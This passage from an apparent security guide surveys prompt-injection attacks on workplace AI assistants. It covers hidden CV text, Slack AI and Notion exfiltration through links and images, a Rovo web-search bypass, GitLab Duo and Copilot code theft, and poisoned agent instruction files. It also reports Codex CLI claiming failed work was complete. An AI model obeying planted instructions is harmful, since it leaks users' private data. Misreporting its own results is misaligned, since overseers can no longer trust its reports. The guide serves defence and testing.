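Under this arrangement, the team loses some of the convenience it bought the assistant for. An engineer can no longer ask one assistant to read a complaint, check the customer's history and draft a reply that deals with both. She has to read the customer's words herself, especially when a fault fits none of the twelve kinds.

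Finally, a person should approve any action that outside text has led to. Willison gives priority to replies that an attacker could see, since data could leak through them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reports Cato's stricter advice to block the assistant's requests to create, add or edit records, or at least to raise an alert. Blocking them would have kept the data out of the Jira ticket, but the engineer would then have to enter every reply herself. Approval is less drastic, though at 30 seconds a reply, checking 200 replies a day takes 100 minutes. Most of this is new work only if the firm had planned to let the assistant reply alone, because an engineer normally reads what she sends.

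The approval screen should show the exact text and who will be able to read it. If it shows only the assistant's description of the action, the engineer may approve a harmless-sounding reply that contains the discounts. Even the full text may not reveal the theft. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, disguised a revenue figure as a meeting date. Approvals also work better when they are rare, so a firm might not require them for changes that outsiders don't see and staff can easily reverse, such as a new category for a ticket.

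### Job applications

Job applications also arrive through public forms, but an applicant who plants text usually wants an interview rather than data. She may add text to her CV that a recruiter won't notice but a computer will read, such as skills she doesn't have or a request to rate her highly. When the recruiter asks an assistant to rank the candidates, it reads the hidden text with the rest of the CV. As with Eve's false memo, the harm is a misleading answer. Nothing leaves the firm, so approved web addresses and checks on replies don't help.

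The harm from hidden text in a job application depends on how close the applicant is to the cutoff. If the ten best applicants get interviews and the tenth scores 78 out of 100, three extra points will put someone with 76 on the shortlist, but ten extra points won't help someone with 60. A firm that measures only the average change in score could miss this harm. It should count how often hidden text changes the shortlist, because each applicant who gets in this way displaces another, who will probably never find out.

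A firm can test its own system with invented CVs. A tester writes twenty that should land near the cut-off and makes two versions of each, identical except for one hidden sentence asking for a high rating. Each version goes into the same pile of other invented CVs in a separate run, with the order shuffled. If the sentence has no effect, it is as likely to be followed by a lower rank as by a higher one, like the toss of a coin. The chance that the version with the sentence ranks higher in at least 15 of the 20 pairs is then

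P = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.02

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. Fifteen or more would be good evidence that the sentence works. A result of ten would show no clear effect of that sentence on that model.

Software can find hidden text in job applications by converting each page to an image, reading the words from the image and comparing them with the text stored in the file. The firm can also use this check to count how many applicants hide text. Some differences are innocent, because a template can leave invisible text behind and the software sometimes misreads unusual fonts, so a recruiter should look at the file before rejecting anyone.

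The same method can protect the ranking. If the firm gives the assistant only the words read from the picture, most hidden text drops out. However, elaborate layouts may cause reading errors that would penalise honest applicants, and visible text remains, including any false claims.

The assistant is safer extracting facts from applications than judging applicants. It can fill in a fixed form with the years of experience and the licences an applicant claims, and the line of the CV where each one appears. The recruiter can then apply her own criteria, which takes more than three hours for 200 applications at one minute per form. She should also read a random sample of the rejected CVs in full, since she can't tell from the shortlist whom the assistant overlooked.

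A job applicant can plant instructions like those in ForcedLeak, so the rules for support tickets also apply to recruitment. CVs should stay out of the shared index. Otherwise, when Bob asks who in the firm knows the northern market, the assistant may recommend an applicant the firm never hired.

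## Setting limits for assistants in Slack, Notion and Atlassian

A job applicant can only send the firm text through its application form. Eve can post in Slack, the firm's chat service, whenever she likes, and she can edit most pages of its wiki. These tools make writing easy for everyone, and that makes them riskier than a file store once an assistant searches them:

- Any member of a Slack workspace can search its public channels without joining them, and members can usually create new channels themselves.
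- Guests may have write access. A freelance designer invited into one channel or onto one page can post there.
- Wiki pages change without notice. A page in Notion or in Confluence, Atlassian's wiki, shows only its latest text, so a colleague who checked a figure last month may not learn that Eve changed it yesterday.

### The Slack AI finding

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how a message in a public channel could expose text from somebody else's private one. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, published the attack in August 2024. It ran as follows:

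1. A developer keeps an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel that only he can read.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, with no other members, and posts a message there. The message names the service and instructs the assistant to answer requests for the key with a fake error message and a link, with the key placed in the link's address.
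3. The developer asks Slack AI for his key. The search finds both his private note and the attacker's message, and the model receives them together.
4. The answer shows the error message and invites him to log in again through the link.
5. If he clicks, his browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker never gains access to the private channel and doesn't need to know the key, but she does need to guess what someone will ask. PromptArmor suspected, but didn't test, that she might not have to name a particular secret, because the search also returned messages about other keys.

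Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's own private channel, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, the developer's colleague asked for a summary of a manager's messages and received a phishing link, this time in an answer that cited the attacker's channel. Two answers can't establish how often citations omit the attacker's channel, but they show that a user couldn't rely on the citations to reveal who had shaped the reply.

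PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient, saying that the information in the first video came from a public channel, which all members can search and view. It added, "This is intended behavior." PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day.

Slack (2024) announced that someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but didn't explain in the announcement what the patch changed. According to SC Media, a news site for security professionals, Slack didn't directly confirm that it had fixed the issue PromptArmor described, though the dates match.

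SC Media also asked about instructions hidden in files and got no answer. Slack AI began drawing on uploaded files and connected drives, as well as messages, on the day PromptArmor sent its report. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought it highly likely that a planted file would work too. If so, an attacker without a Slack account could succeed once an employee uploaded the attacker's PDF.

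### How Slack's assistant works in 2026

Slack says its assistant, now called Slackbot, has direct access to all public information in the workspace, plus the private channels and direct messages that its user can read. It can also search the web and connected services such as Salesforce. This design still lets content planted in a public channel reach the assistant. An assistant whose memory a whole channel shares would add another route for planted content, because any member could influence what it remembers.

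Permission trimming applies at each request. Slack promises that its AI search will never return anything that ordinary search would not. It also lists URL filtering against phishing and measures to reduce the risk of prompt injection, but gives no test results for them. Answers "may" include citations, so Bob still can't conclude much from a missing one.

Administrators can accidentally weaken one of these protections. According to Slack, the content safety filters have three settings: Maximum, Default and None. Default is intended to block prompt attacks, violent language and other unwanted material. An administrator might choose None because the filters block legitimate questions about security, but this would also remove the filters' protection against prompt attacks. Slack's other measures would stay on.

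Large customers can also bar the assistant from reading chosen channels. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* explains that the restriction covers only reading, so members can still use Slackbot to post in those channels. The restriction works well for channels the firm already knows to be confidential or unreliable, but it won't cover a new channel that Eve creates, because nobody will have listed it. Limiting who may create public channels would deal with that more directly.

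Bots that other companies supply need a separate check, because a link they post in Slack can leak data without anyone clicking it. Slack's servers fetch the linked page to show a preview, and that request carries any data in the address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes this flaw in Anthropic's discontinued software for connecting AI agents to Slack and rates it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that PromptArmor found the same weakness in certain Slack bots and in Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio. These findings concern agents that post messages and don't show that Slackbot's own answers leak in this way.

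### The dispute over intended behaviour

Slack patched the flaw, but searching public channels that a user hasn't joined is still "intended behavior". The case for that policy is strong. Slack advertises that Slackbot draws on every public channel its user can access and "builds on what your team has already solved". A firm makes a channel public so that everyone can use what it contains, and a new employee gains most from channels she has never heard of. If Slackbot searched only the channels she had joined, she would have to find the right ones first. Including a public message in an answer also doesn't leak it, because the user was already allowed to read it.

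PromptArmor objected that the victim wasn't in the attacker's channel and would probably never have found it, since it appeared only to people who searched for it by name. Yet in the first demonstration, Slack AI combined a message from that channel with the victim's own notes and didn't cite the message. Users who can read every public channel haven't necessarily decided to trust them all.

Slack and PromptArmor were partly addressing different questions. Slack was correct about who may read a message, but PromptArmor's complaint was about who may influence an answer drawn from private text. Willison (2024), in *20th August 2024*, called the attack "a little hard to follow". That difficulty may be why Slack's reviewers focused on where the information had been posted and overlooked the instruction.

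The content of the message matters too. Slack treats a planted instruction as a fault to be patched and filtered, whereas ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents were behaving as intended when they followed one. A false statement is harder to classify as a fault. If Eve posts that jacket revenue in the north fell by 65 per cent, and the assistant repeats it with a link to her post, the product has worked as designed. The policy is easiest to defend in this case, but it also protects Bob the least.

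Searching only the channels Bob has joined wouldn't reduce his write exposure much, because Eve can join any public channel and post there. But she would have to do it in front of other people. If m colleagues read a message and each would report a suspicious one with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)^m

If each of 50 readers independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a planted message, the chance of at least one report is about 92 per cent. In a channel where Eve is the only member, the chance is zero. Real readers are less vigilant, since everyone may assume that somebody else will speak up, and a plausible false figure may not look suspicious to anyone. A firm that builds its own assistant for Slack could exclude public channels with fewer than, say, five members. The assistant would then miss some small teams' notes,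 and Eve could still get around the limit by persuading a few colleagues to join her channel.

### Notion: two ways out

The findings on Notion, which combines documents, databases and a wiki, concern data theft through planted instructions. The security firm CodeIntegrity reported the first in September 2025, just after Notion 3.0 introduced agents that can carry out tasks on their own. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), CodeIntegrity prepared a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but contained hidden text disguised as an internal work procedure. To trigger the attack, a user only had to upload the PDF and ask for a summary.

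The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then read a client list, put the companies' names and annual revenue into a web address, and passed the address to Notion's web search tool. Willison explained that the tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the search sent the data to the attacker's server. He suggested that Notion could close this channel by accepting only search terms. Notion also let end users connect Gmail, GitHub and Jira, and he doubted they would understand that each connection might create another way for data to leak.

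Notion replied on 22 September that it had improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attachments. Users now had to approve any suspicious or model-written link before an agent opened it, and administrators could turn off the agents' web access.

Three months later PromptArmor found a way to get data out of Notion that didn't depend on the agent opening a link. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a recruiter uploads a CV and asks the assistant to update the notes in a hiring tracker. Hidden instructions in the CV make the assistant collect the tracker's text, put it into an image address and insert the image into the page. Notion then asks the recruiter whether she trusts the outside site.

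Notion saved the edit before she approved it, and her browser had already requested the image, which sent the tracker's contents to the attacker. Refusing the edit would not have prevented the theft. The stolen data included salary expectations, comments on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

Notion used a language model to scan uploaded files for planted instructions. PromptArmor says such a scan can be evaded, but it didn't concentrate on evasion because it was studying how the data got out.

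PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others. HackerOne's reviewers closed the report as "Not Applicable" on 29 December. PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day, explained that the report hadn't reached its team, and fixed the flaw that night. The speed of the repair suggests that the delay came from the review rather than technical difficulty.

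The repair covered edits that the assistant makes to documents. PromptArmor had also found that the drafting assistant in Notion Mail loaded external images in drafts. If a user asked it to write an email using an untrusted page and a confidential one, the untrusted page could expose the confidential one. This flaw exposes less data because that assistant appears to use only the Notion pages its user names. PromptArmor's timeline records no separate repair for it.

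In both main tests, the user uploaded the planted file. PromptArmor lists an ordinary Notion page as another possible place for planted content, and saw no sign that Notion scanned such pages. Eve could probably use one, but neither test shows how often Bob's agent would find her page or obey it.

Notion now lets administrators turn off web search, restrict which addresses agents can reach and require permission before agents visit websites or connect to outside tools. It also keeps audit logs of what each agent does. Turning off web search would have closed the channel that CodeIntegrity used, but probably not the one PromptArmor used, because the recruiter's browser fetched the image.

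Notion also acknowledges that no system offers perfect protection, and it makes customers responsible for their settings on external content. Part of that responsibility falls on individual employees, who can choose which model answers them. The menu includes a warning that smaller models "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection", but an employee in a hurry may still pick the fastest one.

### Atlassian's Rovo

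Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira, Confluence and its other products. It can search outside services that a company connects, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Two security firms published attacks on Rovo in August 2026, and only one of the attacks has a confirmed fix.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise his Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo add the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to the attacker's web address and then open that address. Rovo doesn't ask for approval. When the user returns to the chat, he sees the suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft.

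The attack worked even after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. According to PromptArmor, that setting removed search but not the tool that opens search results, which Rovo could still use to open an address it had composed itself. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from outside addresses in its answers, but didn't demonstrate a complete theft this way.

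PromptArmor reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It wrote again in June and July, and published on 5 August after hearing nothing more. The Hacker News (2026) checked three days later and found no update to the report. It said that nobody had independently reproduced the web-search bypass, and disputed PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click" because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a request.

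The other attack, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), began with a link that put the attacker's request into Rovo's chat window, much as SearchLeak did with Copilot. After one click, Rovo ran the request with the victim's permissions, and a web research agent could send out the results. The Hacker News reports that Varonis extracted a private API key from Confluence and also tested the technique on SharePoint and Outlook data. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward. Neither firm reported any use of its attack against a real organisation.

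Neither test used a Confluence page that a colleague had edited, so there is less direct evidence about Eve planting content on the wiki than about a stranger planting it in a file. PromptArmor also lists outside support tickets and connected services as possible carriers.

Rovo's access follows the permissions in Atlassian's products and in the connected apps, so both attacks exposed what the victim could open. The Hacker News stresses that neither demonstrated a tenant-wide bypass. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), a listing by a threat-tracking service, relays a more serious claim posted on Reddit in September 2026. If true, one customer's data could be exposed to another, but the claim remains unconfirmed and has too little evidence behind it to base a decision on.

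Varonis warns that customers can't fully uninstall Rovo, which is on by default for paying customers. According to The Hacker News, administrators can still block it for individual apps, and Enterprise customers can also limit it to certain groups. If a site runs several Jira products, blocking Rovo in one of them leaves its search and chat available through the others.

### Comparing the controls

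| | Slack | Notion | Atlassian Rovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Members in public channels, guests in channels they have joined | Anyone with edit rights to a page, including guests | Anyone with edit rights in Confluence or Jira, and customers through support tickets |
| What the assistant searches | All public channels, the user's private channels and messages, files, connected services and the web | Pages the user can open, connected services and the web | Jira, Confluence and connected services, within the user's permissions, and the web |
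| Outside links and images | Links pass through a filter against phishing | Suspicious links need approval, and Notion repaired the image flaw in document edits in January 2026 | Rovo displayed outside images and opened addresses it had composed, as of August 2026 |
| What administrators can switch off | AI features, use of files, web search, canvas editing and, for large customers, reading of chosen channels | Web search, chosen addresses and connections to other services | Rovo by app, Rovo by group for Enterprise customers, web search and connected services |

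These settings limit only what the assistant reads and where it can send data, so a firm also has to tighten edit rights on important pages.

Connections between products deserve attention first because they can undo a limit set elsewhere. If the firm connects Slack to Rovo, Eve's message in a public channel may reach Bob through Rovo, even after an administrator has barred Slack's own assistant from that channel. Varonis advises customers to disconnect integrations they don't use, keep Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and finance records, and disable browsing agents that nobody needs.

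Administrators can check these limits with the harmless marker facts from the in-house test. One test account creates a public channel with no other members and posts that Project Heron keeps its spare keys in cabinet 7306. A second account, which has never joined the channel, asks each assistant where the keys are. If an assistant gives the cabinet number, the administrator excludes the channel in Slack and asks again through Slackbot and any other assistant connected to Slack.

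A setting meant to block web access needs to be tested. With web access turned off, a tester directly asks the assistant to fetch a harmless page on a web server that the firm controls. If the server's log shows the request, the assistant can still reach the web. If it doesn't, the tester can ask the assistant to include the page's address as an image, both in an answer and in a document edit, where Notion's approval step failed.

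The firm can lock the few wiki pages that people act on, such as expenses rules and suppliers' bank details, and leave the rest open. Each locked page needs an owner who gets a notice of every change. If a page must stay open to many editors, its owner can compare it with the previous version once a week. A false figure could still mislead colleagues for up to seven days, so a weekly check is too slow for bank details.

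## Reviewing merge requests and issues that a code assistant reads

Software teams already check changes to their code, as the firm would check changes to its locked wiki pages. When a developer proposes a change to the clothing firm's web shop, a colleague reviews it before it takes effect. Many reviewers now ask an assistant to read the proposal first, and the assistant also reads text that the reviewer may never see.

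A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. A proposed change is called a merge request on GitLab and a pull request on GitHub, two services that host repositories. Each request includes a description, comments from other people and a short commit message for each step. An issue is a report of a fault or a request for work. In a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open issues and propose changes.

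Suppose the clothing firm publishes the code of its size calculator and keeps the code of its web shop private. Carol, a developer, asks her assistant whether an outsider's change to the calculator is safe. The assistant needs to read the change's description and discussion, because code alone rarely shows why somebody wants to change it. It also works with Carol's access rights, which cover the web shop. So the outsider can write text that is read by an assistant with access to the firm's private code. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists issue and merge request descriptions, code comments and file contents among the places where malicious instructions can reach its agents.

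### GitLab Duo

*Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (2025), from the software-security vendor Legit Security, describes an attack on Duo, GitLab's built-in assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's researchers planted instructions in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in commit messages and in source code, and Duo responded to them in all of these places. The researchers also disguised the text so that people reading the page would not see it.

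In the main demonstration, the hidden text was in the source code of a merge request to a public project. When the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo fetched the code changes from a merge request in a private iOS app project the victim was working on and put them into an image address. The victim's browser sent the code out when it requested the image. According to Legit Security, the same method could expose confidential issues, including reports of unpatched security flaws.

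Legit Security reported the attack on 12 February 2025. GitLab confirmed the display flaw, acknowledged the planted instructions as a security issue and said it had fixed both. The published patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to addresses outside gitlab.com. That blocks this way of sending data out, but Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* concluded that the risk remained. The researchers had also made Duo describe a malicious merge request as safe, and that attack doesn't need an image.

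### CamoLeak

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a similar flaw in Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* gives it a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Mayraz put instructions in a hidden comment in a pull request's description. GitHub officially supports these comments, which don't appear on the page, and the usual notification to the repository's owner didn't show this one either. When a different user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions.

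Mayraz first had Copilot put the contents of a private repository into a link, which the victim would have to click. An image could send the data without a click, but GitHub restricts where images can come from. He found a way round that restriction and could then extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project's issue. He also made Copilot search the victim's code for the label of an Amazon cloud key and send him the result.

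GitHub had turned off all images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025 to fix the flaw. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* (Underhill, 2025) also reports the repair. Turning off images would not by itself stop the version with a link.

### A public issue that led into private repositories

Some developers connect a general assistant to their GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Cato's Jira demonstration also used. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository and several private ones. An attacker opened an issue containing planted text in the public repository. When the user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent read the text, opened the private repositories and published what it found in a pull request to the public one. The leaked details included the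 user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The attacker needed no image or link, because anyone could read the pull request. By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every action and stop watching.

Invariant Labs says the connector's code has no flaw, so GitHub can't solve the problem with a patch to the connector alone. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise attributes the leak to prompt injection and to the agent's use of the user's own account. Invariant Labs, which sells a product for enforcing such rules, proposes that an agent may use only one repository per session. If r₁ to rₙ are the repositories in its successive actions, the rule is

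r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ

After reading the public issue, the agent could no longer open a private repository. The rule works like separate searches for internal and outside material, and has a similar drawback. Carol couldn't ask in one session whether a change to the size calculator would break the web shop. The rule also doesn't protect the repository the agent is working in, where a planted instruction could still lead it to write bad code.

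### Instruction files that every teammate loads

Repositories also contain files written for assistants, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files explain, for example, how to run the tests or which conventions the team follows. A filter that looks for planted instructions is of little use here, because the files are meant to contain instructions.

If Carol approves a merge request that adds one bad line to this file, her colleagues' assistants load the line as soon as her colleagues update their copies of the repository. In a team of 12 developers who each give their assistant five tasks a day, assistants may load the file 60 times a day. If the line causes harm in 1 per cent of tasks, independently, the chance of at least one harmful result in a day is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. Reverting the change removes the line from the main version, but the line stays in any copy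 that a developer hasn't updated and in branches (separate lines of work) created while it was there.

The bad line may also be an honest mistake. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of sensible rules. One rule conflicted with another on his test tasks. Three agents followed the task and scored almost the same with and without the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the conflicting rule, and its pass rate on tests it couldn't see fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. In 11 of 36 steps it reported the work complete when it had failed more than half of those tests.

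### Success rates on coding agents

The highest success rates come from attacks planted in instruction files. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports tests of 314 planted texts in such files. In the code editor Cursor, between 66.9 and 84.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. A follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), reports success rates of 41 to 84 per cent and includes the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

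Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tested newer models against a different attack. They put malicious scripts into the set-up and test files of 20 real open-source projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary work to do there. An attack succeeded if a secret that the researchers had placed in the environment reached their server. Over 1,920 runs, the result depended heavily on the task:

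| What the user asked for | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests is also one of the first things a reviewer might ask an assistant to do with an outsider's contribution. Codex rarely warned the user during this task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it treated the test files as tools to use, but was more likely to inspect files during installation. The tasks ranked in a similar order with GPT-5.5 and with two other coding agents, though Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted best.

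In these tests, writing security rules into the instruction file produced more warnings but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run. All the agents could act without asking permission, so approval prompts might have lowered the success rates.

Dhuri also turned off permission prompts when he tested instructions planted in material that the agents had to read. With a neutral file and nothing to block forbidden requests, an access token left the repository in 2 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. In other runs, a filter between the agents and the test service blocked every forbidden request, whether or not the agent had the rules file.

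### Assistants that run without a question

A build pipeline is a set of programs that the hosting service runs automatically, such as to test a change or publish a release. Some teams put an assistant there to sort new issues. The attacker then doesn't have to wait for Carol to ask anything, and can try as often as he likes. If each malicious issue independently had a one in five chance of working, at least one of ten would work about 89 per cent of the time.

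The best-documented incident happened at Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant. According to the company's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline set up Claude on 21 December 2025 to analyse every new GitHub issue and allowed it to run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, so an attacker could make Claude run their program by putting an instruction in an issue's title.

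The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code and no access to the passwords for publishing it. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the job that published a new version each night, which had those passwords. An attacker could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to load.

Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command every time. Khan says in *Clinejection* he reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and received no answer to repeated messages. He published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its passwords, but deleted the wrong password for npm, the public store from which developers install such programs.

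On 17 February, someone used the surviving password to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Likhith (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, counted about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no unauthorised change to its repository.

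The intruder's first step remains uncertain. Khan saw signs that someone tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the sorting job the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm that the intruder used it. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* states more firmly that a planted issue title led to the theft. Either way, the flaw exposed the password, and Rizwan calls Cline's arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

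Researchers have found the same weakness elsewhere. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes how Noma Security attacked GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service for running such assistants. Noma opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the assistant copied text from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub's safeguards failed after Noma varied the wording. The attack worked because the test organisation had let the assistant read its other repositories. Novee Security also found exploitable flaws in issue-handling set-ups for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex (SC Media, *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*). The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations.

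Real attempts still seem rare. Nakibly (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI and found attacks in about one of every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. The attacks targeted project maintainers' own agents for sorting, reviewing and building. His count leaves out visible instructions, such as the issue title in Khan's test.

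According to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」*, a Japanese news summary of the study, the search found 43 attacks, and the researchers replayed them against five models. Four models obeyed none of the attacks, and the fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, obeyed 8. Teams often choose small, cheap models to sort large numbers of issues, so those models may read the most text from strangers.

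### Misleading, stealing and changing

The evidence differs for the three kinds of harm that planted text can do in code review.

| Harm | Shown on deployed products | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading a reviewer | Duo described a malicious merge request as safe | A reviewer who relies on the assistant |
| Stealing private code or data | Duo, Copilot Chat, the GitHub connector with Claude, GitHub Agentic Workflows | Access to private material and a way to send it out |
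| Changing code | Duo and Copilot Chat suggested malicious packages, and Cursor ran planted commands | A developer who accepts the suggestion, or an agent that may run commands |

The evidence is strongest for theft, because four demonstrations put private text where an outsider could read it. Legit Security showed that planted content can lead an assistant to give misleading advice, but not how often this happens, and such advice would look much like an ordinary wrong answer. The Cline incident is the only one of these cases known to have affected users. The intruder altered the published program but not the source code.

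In February 2026, an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw tried to make an assistant change a project's code. Heal Security reports that the attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to commit unauthorised changes and post fake approvals. Claude Code detected the attempt and refused.

### A review procedure

Reviewers first need to see the text the assistant reads. Software can compare the stored text of a description, comment or file with what the page displays, as the recruiter's check does for CVs. An alarm for any hidden text would mostly report harmless text, because two thirds of Nakibly's 2,281 findings were teams' own notes to their agents and only 2 per cent were attacks. It would be better to remove hidden text from outsiders' contributions before the assistant reads them, and to show the reviewer what was removed.

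The assistant should also read the version of the text that existed when its job started. The Next Web describes an attack on Anthropic's tool in which someone edits a trusted user's issue after the job has started but before Claude reads it.

A named owner should have to approve every change to an instruction file, reading it as carefully as code. The same rule makes sense for set-up and test files, given how often scripts in those files succeeded in Zhu's tests. While a change is under review, the assistant should load the instruction file from the approved version of the project. Otherwise an attacker could use the proposed change to rewrite the assistant's instructions, as hackerbot-claw tried to do. If a bad line gets through, the owner has to remove it from open branches as well as the main version, and check whether an assistant has copied it into other files.

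The assistant's access token should cover only the repository under review. To sort issues, the assistant needs permission to read them and perhaps to label them. Assistants such as Copilot Chat and Duo use the permissions of the person asking, so Carol could review outside contributions from a second account that can't open the web shop's code. She would have to switch accounts, and the assistant couldn't compare the calculator with the shop from the second account.

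Finally, the pipeline should run unapproved contributions without passwords or other secrets. This rule matters even without AI. StepSecurity describes how hackerbot-claw targeted a popular project whose quality check automatically ran the proposer's script with the project's access. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* advises against ever running outside code in a job with that access. The job that runs unapproved contributions also shouldn't share a cache with the job that publishes releases, and an assistant that only sorts issues doesn't need to run commands at all. A maintainer's approval for further testing covers one exact version of a contribution, so any later edit needs a new approval.

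If a secret may have leaked, the team should revoke it and then try to use it, to confirm that it no longer works. Cline had relied on npm's management page, which listed no active passwords even though the exposed one still worked.

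## Checking custom assistants before colleagues share them

A repository's instruction file steers the assistant of every developer on the team. Office staff can do much the same with a custom assistant. One user configures it with instructions, files and connections, then shares it with others. At the clothing firm, Alice makes one called Price Helper. She tells it how to answer questions about discounts, uploads the price list, connects it to the order system and shares it with the 40 people in sales. Eve becomes a co-editor to keep the price list current.

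If Price Helper answers only from the price list instead of searching everything Bob can open, his write exposure for price questions falls to two people, Alice and Eve. But those two can now change the answers that all 40 colleagues get, and few people will question an assistant that a manager recommended.

### The parts and who can change them

A reviewer can divide a custom assistant into five parts. The table describes the usual arrangement, which a firm should confirm for its own product.

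| Part | Who can change it | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The maker and co-editors | Only different answers |
| Uploaded files | The maker and co-editors, by uploading a new copy | A changed file, if the answer links to it and they open it |
| Live connections to sites, web pages and databases | Anyone who can write to the source | New content, if they open the source |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Anyone whose conversations the assistant stores | Usually nothing |
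| The account it acts under | The maker, when setting up a connection | Nothing, until they get data they couldn't open themselves |

An assistant's instructions are often spread across more than one text box. In *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Bargury (2024) took apart an assistant made in Copilot Studio. Michael Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. A new assistant could already contain 16 ready-made topics, or scripted conversation paths, and most makers left them unchanged. Makers also wrote a short description of each action, which helped the assistant decide when to use it. A misleading description could trigger the action at the wrong moment, so a reviewer who reads only the main instructions may miss planted text.

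Uploaded files and live connections also carry different risks. Bargury noted that an uploaded file doesn't change, whereas a web page can, and may belong to someone else. If the maker links to an internal site, the assistant also reads every page beneath that address, including pages added later.

### What the sharing settings allow

Copilot Studio keeps each assistant in an environment, a container to which administrators attach rules about data and sharing. According to Microsoft (2026), administrators can limit how widely makers share their assistants, including by capping the number of recipients. The recommended settings require users to sign in. A maker who turns off this requirement gets a warning while designing the assistant and another when publishing it. Makers get similar warnings if they let a tool run under their own login.

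Those warnings catch accidents, but a maker who means harm can click past them, so the firm also needs rules that makers can't override. Administrators can block assistants that don't require sign-in, for one environment or the whole tenant, and can restrict the use of makers' logins.

Staff can also share agents in SharePoint, GPTs and projects in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Gems in Google's Gemini and projects in Anthropic's Claude. Their sharing menus differ from Copilot Studio's, and comparisons can go out of date because vendors change the defaults. Bargury noted in 2024 that Copilot Studio's sign-in default had previously been different from the one he showed. An administrator can answer the main questions about any of these products with two or three test accounts.

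| Question | Copilot Studio in February 2026 | Test for any product |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the assistant? | Signed-in users, unless the maker turns sign-in off and no rule prevents it | Open the link from an account outside the group, then without signing in |
| Whose access does it use? | The user's by default for tools, but the maker can substitute their own | Ask about a marker fact in a file that only the maker can read |
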